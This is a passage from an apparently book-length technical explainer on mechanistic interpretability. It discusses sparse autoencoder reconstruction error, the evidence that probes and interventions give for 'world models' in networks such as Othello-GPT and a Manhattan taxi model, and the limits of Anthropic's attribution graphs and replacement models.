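Whether bigger SAEs will solve the problem depends on what the error consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error of hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. ("Dark matter" is the field's nickname for whatever SAEs leave unexplained.) For each SAE, they fitted the best linear map from the original activation to the error, so that each number in the predicted error is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. On new activations, these maps accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, whereas they would have failed if the error were pure noise.

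They could therefore write each activation as a sum:

activation = SAE reconstruction + linear error + nonlinear error

Missing features should show up in the linear error. Suppose an SAE has no feature for a particular London borough. When a text mentions the borough, the activation has a component along the borough's direction, and the error does too because the SAE can't reconstruct it. A linear map can measure this component in the activation and predict the same amount in the error, as long as the direction is nearly orthogonal to those the SAE has learned.

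The linear error shrank as SAEs grew, as expected if larger SAEs were picking up missing features. But in the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant when the number of active features per token did not change. Engels and colleagues extrapolated these trends to still larger SAEs and divided the error into three parts: absent features, which a larger SAE would learn; linear error that would remain even at very large sizes; and nonlinear error, which would also remain. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as SAEs grew, although there were too few SAEs to be sure of the trend.

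*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a curve fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B. On this curve, the variance that a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained is 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^(−0.317), which comes to about 31% with 16,000 features and 22% with a million. It stays above 18.6% however many features the autoencoder has, but this floor is an extrapolation, as it is for GPT-4.

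Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes, such as activating the wrong feature or getting its strength wrong, although the model may also store some information in a form other than directions. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew every feature present. Their estimate of the nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount of noise they added to imitate the SAE's mistakes, but only 0.14 with the amount they added to the activations themselves. If they are right, a different tool might avoid the nonlinear error, but adding more features of the same kind might not.

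Their attempts to remove it had limited success. A slower, more careful search for the best features to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model could predict some of the nonlinear error, but at most about 10% of the total error. They concluded there was room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger."

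More specialised training data seems to help with the missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. This fits the account of Engels and colleagues, since an SAE trained on one field can use its features for that field's concepts.

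### Whether more features means more concepts

A larger SAE could also reduce its error without finding any new concepts. Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. The months of the year, for instance, might lie around a circle, with December next to January. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. An SAE can approximate a circle with a few directions, but it can reduce the error slightly more with dozens of features, each active on a short arc. If adding features to common manifolds keeps reducing the error, the SAE may keep doing so and never learn rarer concepts.

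Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. Rank the concepts from most to least common, and suppose that the frequency of the i-th is proportional to i^−(1+α). Suppose also that the error on any one concept falls as n^−β when the SAE gives it n features. If β is larger than α, extra features soon stop being useful on common concepts, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N, the total number of features. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found grows only as

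N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many features finds only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept was a single direction. An SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because nearly all the remaining features went to the manifold.

The researchers don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. The danger was clearest for artificial manifolds in which every point had the same strength. When they let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, SAEs stopped benefiting from additional features after about two per dimension. Dividing up a manifold should also produce tightly packed directions, but the researchers found few in the Gemma Scope SAEs. For now, this is a reason to check what a larger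 SAE has learned, but it isn't evidence that features in large SAEs are wasted.

### Whether the missing part matters

Engels and colleagues tested whether the model uses the SAE's error by adding the linear or the nonlinear part of it back to the reconstruction and running the model. Each part reduced the loss by roughly as much as its size would predict, so the model uses the activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar result for circuits built from SAE features, where removing the errors at the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

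SAE errors matter, but there is no good evidence that they are especially harmful for their size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that they raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. But according to Engels and colleagues, later work found that the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another.

The concepts an SAE leaves out are also unlikely to be a random sample of those the model represents. SAEs tend to learn common concepts first, as they did with the London boroughs and the artificial directions. A researcher who examines only the features is therefore most likely to miss rare concepts, which may be the ones they were looking for.

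A component that accounts for little of the variance in a model's activity can still have a large effect on its output. In Anthropic's July 2026 global workspace paper, a component with a median of 6% to 7% of the variance of certain concept vectors affected the model's answers far more than the remainder did. Lampinen (2025) warns in *Representation biases* that networks can represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, so an analysis that favours high variance may also favour simple features.

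A direction can also have high variance but little effect on a model's output. The survey describes a model in which the direction with the most variance at one point had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used only two. So the 35% of variance that may be unexplained in Claude 3 Sonnet could account for much more or much less than 35% of its behaviour.

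### When an announcement gives no figure

If a laboratory says it has mapped a model's mind, or that it can see what the model is thinking, it matters a great deal how much of the model's activity the SAE captures. That fraction matters little for a narrower claim, such as that one feature responds to errors in code.

To judge a claim about how much of a model's activity is explained, a reader should first ask how much the model's loss rises when it runs on the reconstructions, and at how many layers the researchers substituted them. The researchers should report the rise itself or its equivalent in training compute, because a percentage "recovered" depends on how bad the baseline is. If they report the variance explained, they should also say whether they rescaled the activations and how much of the variance lies in a single direction. If their evidence is a change in behaviour, the reader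 should ask whether they left the reconstruction error in place when they produced the change.

Percentages from different papers may not be comparable. The survey found that researchers use "dark matter" to mean unexplained variance, the influence that passes through the errors in a circuit diagram, and the share of prompts they couldn't explain to their own satisfaction. If a laboratory can't provide any of these figures, its announcement may still be good evidence that it found some interpretable features, but readers can't tell how much it missed.

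## "World model": what probes show

An SAE learns a model's concepts without labels, and it misses some of them. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can train a linear probe for it instead. Researchers have used probes to support one of the field's most ambitious claims, that a network trained only to predict the next token has learned a "world model".

"World model" has at least three meanings, which a network trained on the moves of a board game can illustrate. In the weakest sense, the network has a world model if a researcher can work out the position of the pieces from its activations. In a stronger sense, the network must keep its representation of the position current as the game goes on and use it to choose the next move. In the strongest sense, it must have learned a compact set of rules that would still work in a new situation, such as a larger board.

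A good probe is enough to show that facts can be read from a network's activations. The claim that the network tracks a state is about what it uses, the third step on the scale of evidence, so it also requires interventions. The claim that the network has learned general rules requires tests on tasks that differ from the training task.

### What a probe's score means

A high probe score shows that a simple formula can predict the property from the activations, at least on inputs like those in the test. It doesn't show that the network computed the property, because a flexible probe can learn to compute it itself.

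In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If it does nearly as well as on the real task, its score on the real task is weak evidence about what the network represents. Another common check is to train the probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

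The input can also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a predictor can achieve without the network, using simple features of the input such as the letters in a name. The ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe is informative to the extent that it recovers some of it:

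share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Some published probes are barely more accurate than a text classifier. One set predicts a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chatbot, with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the words of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. The conversations came from role-play meant to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high scores don't show whether the model represents its users.

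Probes for whether a statement is true did much better on a harder test. Garg found that for statements comparing the sizes of numbers, the wording alone predicts whether they are true 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe that does well on them shows little. But probes trained on those statements were also 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, while a classifier trained on the wording of the number statements did no better than chance.

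Even a probe that far exceeds its floor may have found information that the network never uses.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They ran 39,585 place names through the models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of the probes' training data. They explained 86% for places in the United States, but only 36% for places within New York City. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in the death years of historical figures.

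Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised a serious objection, which is that a probe could draw a good map even if the model had no information about where countries are. The model would only need one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on. The probe could give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude or longitude, learned entirely from its training labels, and every place would land in the middle of its country.

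Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, then checked where the probe put places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places' predictions that landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents relative positions, because a hierarchy of regional features that don't follow national borders might produce the same result.

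Place names also contain clues to location. Garg used only short sequences of letters from the names and explained 61% of the variation in location for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The Llama 2 probes explained 63% to 77% of the variation that the letters left unexplained, so spelling can't account for those results. Spelling can account for the New York results, where the letters alone explained 33% of the variation, compared with 36% for the largest model and 22% for the smallest. This is probably because many of the New York names include a borough or a number.

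Probes can read all of these facts from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark looked at individual neurons for evidence that the model uses them. They gave the smallest Llama 2 model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed one date-sensitive neuron at a range of values. Changing that neuron could change the predicted decade in all three cases. This is causal evidence about one neuron, but it isn't enough to show that the model uses a map. They didn't, for example, move a city's represented position and check whether the model's answers about its neighbours changed to match.

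The paper's title claims only that language models represent space and time, which the probes support in the sense that facts about both can be read from the models. In the original abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark went much further, writing that models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". They later revised this to "basic ingredients of a world model", which is far closer to their evidence. Even in the earlier version, they wrote in the discussion that they conjectured, but had not shown, that these representations underlie a fuller causal model that the network uses for prediction.

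### Othello-GPT

The evidence for a tracked state is stronger in a much smaller network. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line between two of the player's own, so one move can change the colour of many discs.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no information about a board, colours or rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any of the games that began on C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

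They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only a little better than on a network with random weights (about 27%). Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Such a probe might have worked out the board from a record of the moves. But on the random network, which also preserves some information about the moves, the nonlinear probes were still wrong about 25% of the time.

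The interventions are more persuasive. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its computation. If the network relied on this representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. They took as many of its top predictions as there were legal moves, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. On 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its original predictions were scored against the altered board. On 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Those positions can't have appeared in the training data, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the altered board.

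Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. Othello-GPT represents a disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction represents "black" on both. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Adding one of these directions to the activations also changed the network's moves. Its predictions averaged 0.10 errors when the intervention changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when it removed a disc, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention.

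Garg's comparison shows how much a probe's result depends on its labels. A predictor that uses who placed each disc, but doesn't track which discs have flipped, gets about 80% of the squares right. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so it closed (0.74 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = −30% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the probe closed 92% of the gap.

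Othello-GPT therefore has and uses a representation of the board, but "tracked" only loosely describes how it produces one. A person follows the game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do that, up to 60 in all. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to compute each board largely from the list of moves.

From about the middle of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use a simpler route when few squares are empty. Editing its representation of the board still changed the predictions late in the game (0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit), so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler route.

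Li and colleagues described the work for a wider audience in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient. The network in the experiment had a vocabulary of 60 squares and was not trained on sentences. The experiment shows that training on next-token prediction can produce an internal state that the network uses, but a claim about a particular language model needs its own evidence.

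### A taxi network's map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a model can produce legal moves and support accurate probes even when its world model is incoherent. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. Because columns are rarely full, a program that picks them at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it has no information about the board.

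They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same place, a network should accept the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If the routes lead to different places, it should recognise continuations that are possible from only one of them, which they call distinction.

The main experiment used transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets on the map used. Some networks learned from shortest routes, others from "noisy" shortest routes that imitate the effects of traffic, and others from random walks. In the results below, a perfect map would score 1 on both compression and distinction.

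| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for location | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The networks also struggled with detours. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. At a replacement rate of 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk network was far more robust, with 93% of its routes valid at 50% and 51% valid at 75%. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from 6,400 of its routes had streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

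Sceptics can overstate results too. MIT's news item, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding of the world*, extended the paper's findings to generative AI as a whole. Those findings were mixed. The Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, while a copy trained on championship games did badly.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location at least 90% of the time. They also edited the location in 200 test cases where the taxi was one move from its destination, replacing its intersection in the activations with another that was also next to the destination but required a different turn. The network chose the correct turn for the new intersection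 in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections and none when they made no edit. A separate signal represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The bad routes had another cause. The network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions, and the signal for the taxi's current location weakens when the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination. Another intersection can then interfere, and the network may output a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map.

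This changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that had failed the test, the activations identified the same, correct intersection after both routes. When they strengthened the signal for the correct location throughout each ride, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The repair is only partial, and the network does fail on unusual routes, but those failures don't show that it lacks a map.

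The random-walk network is good evidence for a tracked state, and in one respect better evidence than Othello-GPT, because it carries its estimate of the taxi's location forward from one move to the next. Using the same test, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the shortest-route network's intersections, so that network is not good evidence for a tracked state, and the original verdict on it seems right. The training method matters as well as the data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state produced a visibly more consistent street map.

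### Rules or a bag of heuristics

A network can represent a board or map accurately without having learned general rules. In 2024, students in a training programme Nanda had created studied how Othello-GPT computes its board and found many local rules. One marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. A person needs only one rule about trapped discs for the whole board, while this one covers a few squares in one row and is sometimes wrong. The network usually gets the board right by combining many of these local rules.

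This is central to the sceptical case that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) makes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Mitchell thinks a world model should capture something causal and abstract about the world and be efficient to use. The original nonlinear probes didn't impress Mitchell, since a powerful probe might have computed the board state itself, rather than reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes did, especially after Mitchell and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result.

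Mitchell accepts that the interventions show the board representation has a causal role, but still compares a bag of local rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets with a complicated system of circles. Such rules can be accurate for the cases they were built for but hard to adapt, for instance to a 10-by-10 board. In February 2025, Mitchell concluded that there was not yet strong evidence that large language models have abstract world models.

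The best reply starts from evidence that Mitchell accepts. Othello-GPT computed the right moves even for boards that can't occur, so the board is a real step in its computation, even if the model works out the board in an untidy way. People's models are partial too. Mitchell thinks people probably combine abstract models with heuristics, and taxi drivers know a city even though much of their knowledge consists of facts about particular junctions. The 10-by-10 board is also an awkward test for Othello-GPT, which has no tokens for the extra squares.

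I find no way for this reply to establish general rules, though.

A person who has learned how discs flip can move to a larger board in minutes. The experiments on Othello-GPT show no comparable ability in the model, and support only the claim that it tracks the state of the board.

Other game-playing networks may use more than heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents the best moves for future turns, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. Looking ahead is a more general method than matching local patterns, although the result covers only certain positions.

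### From orbits to gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether a transformer that could predict orbits had learned general rules resembling Newton's laws. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with laws that also apply to many other problems.

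They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, as lists of coordinates. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had already organised its predictions around Newton's laws should need few examples to learn this. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions were poor.

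In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law that the network's predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was close to Newton's. The same search recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

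Force is hard to predict from a planet's coordinates because it depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. That could explain errors in the size of the force, but it doesn't explain why distance is missing from three of the five formulas. The study is good evidence that this network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task.

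Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a game-playing network further to predict the whole board, it often got the board wrong but recovered enough of it to get the set of legal moves right, as its original task required. This is compatible with the accurate probes for Othello-GPT, because a network can represent a fact without relying on it when it learns something new. Grouping positions by their legal moves doesn't rule out an accurate map either. In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, and Beckmann and colleagues found that this limits the damage when the network confuses two of them.

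A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), traced the orbit network's failure to assumptions missing from its design. When simple, general assumptions were added, such as a bias towards smooth representations of space, transformers learned a Newtonian model. Context length determined which model of motion they learned. The 2025 result therefore applies to one network and its training. It doesn't establish a limit on transformers, or on current language models, which are far larger and learn from very different data.

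## Replacement models and how far they match the original

Probes and SAEs help researchers find out what a network's activations contain. To explain how the network gets from a prompt to an answer, they also need to know which features activate which others, and which of them determine the next token. Two Anthropic papers from March 2025 present a way to draw these connections as a diagram called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, adds numbers and answers two-step questions, among other things.

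The graph, however, is a diagram of the replacement model, a partly substituted copy of Claude, rather than of Claude itself. Ameisen and colleagues write in their introduction that attribution graphs "describe the steps a model used to produce an output". Later they write, more carefully, that the graphs describe interactions in the replacement model, which may differ from those in the original. The first wording is justified only to the extent that the two models work in the same way.

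### Training a substitute for the MLPs

Circuits are hard to trace through SAE features because there is usually a nonlinear MLP between one feature and a later one, so the effect of the first on the second depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested the idea on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, where transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

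Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ, a(k) lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) is a learned matrix that turns those strengths into a contribution to ŷ(ℓ). As with an SAE, training penalises reconstruction errors and feature activity.

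The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%. The error was therefore almost twice as high for Haiku, the commercial model that the public heard about.

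### The full replacement model

The obvious way to test a replacement model is to run it on its own. In the full replacement model, the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) predictions replace every MLP output, while attention works as usual. This is a hard test because errors build up. A wrong prediction in an early layer changes the inputs to features in later layers, and the CLT was trained only on activations from the original model, not on the slightly wrong ones that the replacement model produces.

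With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time on a selected set of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluded the books, and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Including the easy tokens would probably raise the figure, while including tokens that the original gets wrong might lower it. Summaries of the result tend to omit these conditions. The paper's own introduction gives it as about 50% "of cases", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, as about 50% of prompts from the Pile. The figure was also measured on the research model and may not hold for Haiku.

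With every MLP replaced, the copy makes the same prediction as the model it is supposed to explain on half of these tokens and a different prediction on the other half. Matching half is still an achievement. The rate rose as CLTs grew, and it was higher than for separate per-layer transcoders or for a copy that kept only the most active neurons.

### The local replacement model

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a second copy, the local replacement model, in two steps. They draw their graphs from this copy rather than from the full replacement model.

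First they run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from each earlier one. They also record the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to keep their size under control. The copy uses these recorded values and doesn't compute its own. Then, at every position and layer, they subtract the CLT's prediction from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a constant:

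real output = CLT's prediction + (real output − CLT's prediction)

The copy now matches the original exactly on this prompt, in every activation and every output score, but it would do so however bad the CLT was. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 10. If a good CLT predicts 9, the correction is 1. If a useless CLT always predicts 0, the correction is 10. Either way the copy ends up with 10, so the exact match is no evidence that the features explain anything. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out.

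The local model is still useful because its corrections stop an early error from affecting everything after it, so a researcher can study features under the conditions that the original model created. Freezing attention and normalisation also makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, so contributions add up. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a complicated function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. They also state that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. When a paper says that a replacement model "matches the original", readers need to know whether it means the local model or the one without corrections.

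### From a prompt to a diagram

One of their examples is the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes, and the candidate next tokens. The arrow from one feature to another has the strength

influence = (activation of the first feature) × (weight from the first to the second)

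The weight between two features covers every linear route from one to the other, including routes through the frozen attention. If the "Digital" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "D", it contributes 1 to the second feature's input. The contributions from all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds a threshold. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in.

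Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm therefore estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and deletes the least influential ones. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

Researchers then label the features by hand and combine those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. Three features in the example respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the first letter matters for the acronym, so they go into one group. In the finished diagram, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying their first letter, and those lead to "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that was good enough. They choose each group to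 suit a single prompt. In an example about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that identify a prompt as a maths problem. This is a reasonable way to make a readable figure, but it means the paper's scores describe much larger graphs than the ones most readers look at. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, in an earlier study of circuits built from SAE features, the circuits that the researchers actually interpreted preserved only 0.21 of the behaviour, where 1 is all of it.

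### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the influence on each node that comes from features or prompt tokens, averaged with more weight on important nodes. The stricter replacement score counts only the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to prompt tokens, because influence that starts at an error node is unexplained.

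The difference matters for long chains. Take an output that gets 90% of its input from feature A and 10% from an error node. Feature A likewise gets 90% from feature B, and B gets 90% from the prompt. Then

completeness = 0.9

replacement = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph from the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. These are scores for one example graph, not averages. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness on the same prompt was almost as good (0.78), but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

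Part of the CLT's advantage may come from its shorter chains. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path length from prompt to output was 2.3 in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Error nodes can contribute at every step, so a graph with fewer steps tends to score higher. The higher score is an improvement only if the original model also takes few steps.

Both scores also don't account for whether an influence raises or lowers the output. They measure only how much of the local replacement model runs through labelled parts, so they can be high even if the original model works differently.

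### What the graph leaves out

On some prompts, error nodes hide the computation researchers want to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with most of its words scrambled, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features came from. They didn't find this surprising, because the text was unlike what the CLT usually handles. But strange prompts written to get around safeguards are among those safety researchers would most want to understand.

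Frozen attention causes a different kind of gap, because the method takes attention patterns as given and does not explain how they arise. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces the second "Sally" to the first, but does not show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than some other word. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that in many cases this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

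Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in some of what was missing. Each attention layer contains many units called heads, and each head gives every pair of positions a score that determines how much one position reads from the other. The score multiplies the activation at one position by the activation at the other. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

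score = Σ (strength of feature i at the reading position) × (strength of feature j at the source position) × (weight for the pair i, j)

plus terms for constants and reconstruction errors. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the heads that copied the name responded to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed that feature from the "Sally" position in these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

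To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders. As a result, influences through the MLPs were no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt studied. For the question about the war, they found that the heads responded to features marking a correct answer, and that moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. Error nodes still partly hid how the model identified 1945 as correct.

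The graphs also leave out inactive features, though a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature is off. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names can suppress features for declining to answer, and the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. Researchers can find them by comparing a prompt containing a famous name with one containing an invented name, and adding any feature active in either. But they need a hypothesis before they start, and part of the method's appeal is that it can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of.

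### The right output by another route

Even with no error nodes and a full account of attention, the copy could still reach the right output in the wrong way. There are many ways to sort a list, and the sorted list doesn't reveal which one a program used. Chris Olah of Anthropic showed that transcoders can have this problem in a deliberately simple experiment. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, started with a network whose mechanism was known exactly, because it did nothing but compute the absolute value of each number in its input:

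|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network needs two units for each number, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained to imitate the network on random inputs learned almost exactly those units.

Olah then added one repeated example, p, with a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere, and made it about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that was active on p and output p. It also adjusted the three ordinary features so that they stayed off for that input. The transcoder's output was correct, but it got there by memorising p, while the original network has no unit for p and processes each number separately.

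The penalty on active features favours memorising p, because the memorised version uses only one active feature, while handling p in the ordinary way uses three. Olah found that a memorising feature appears when the product of the example's repetition and the penalty's strength is high enough.

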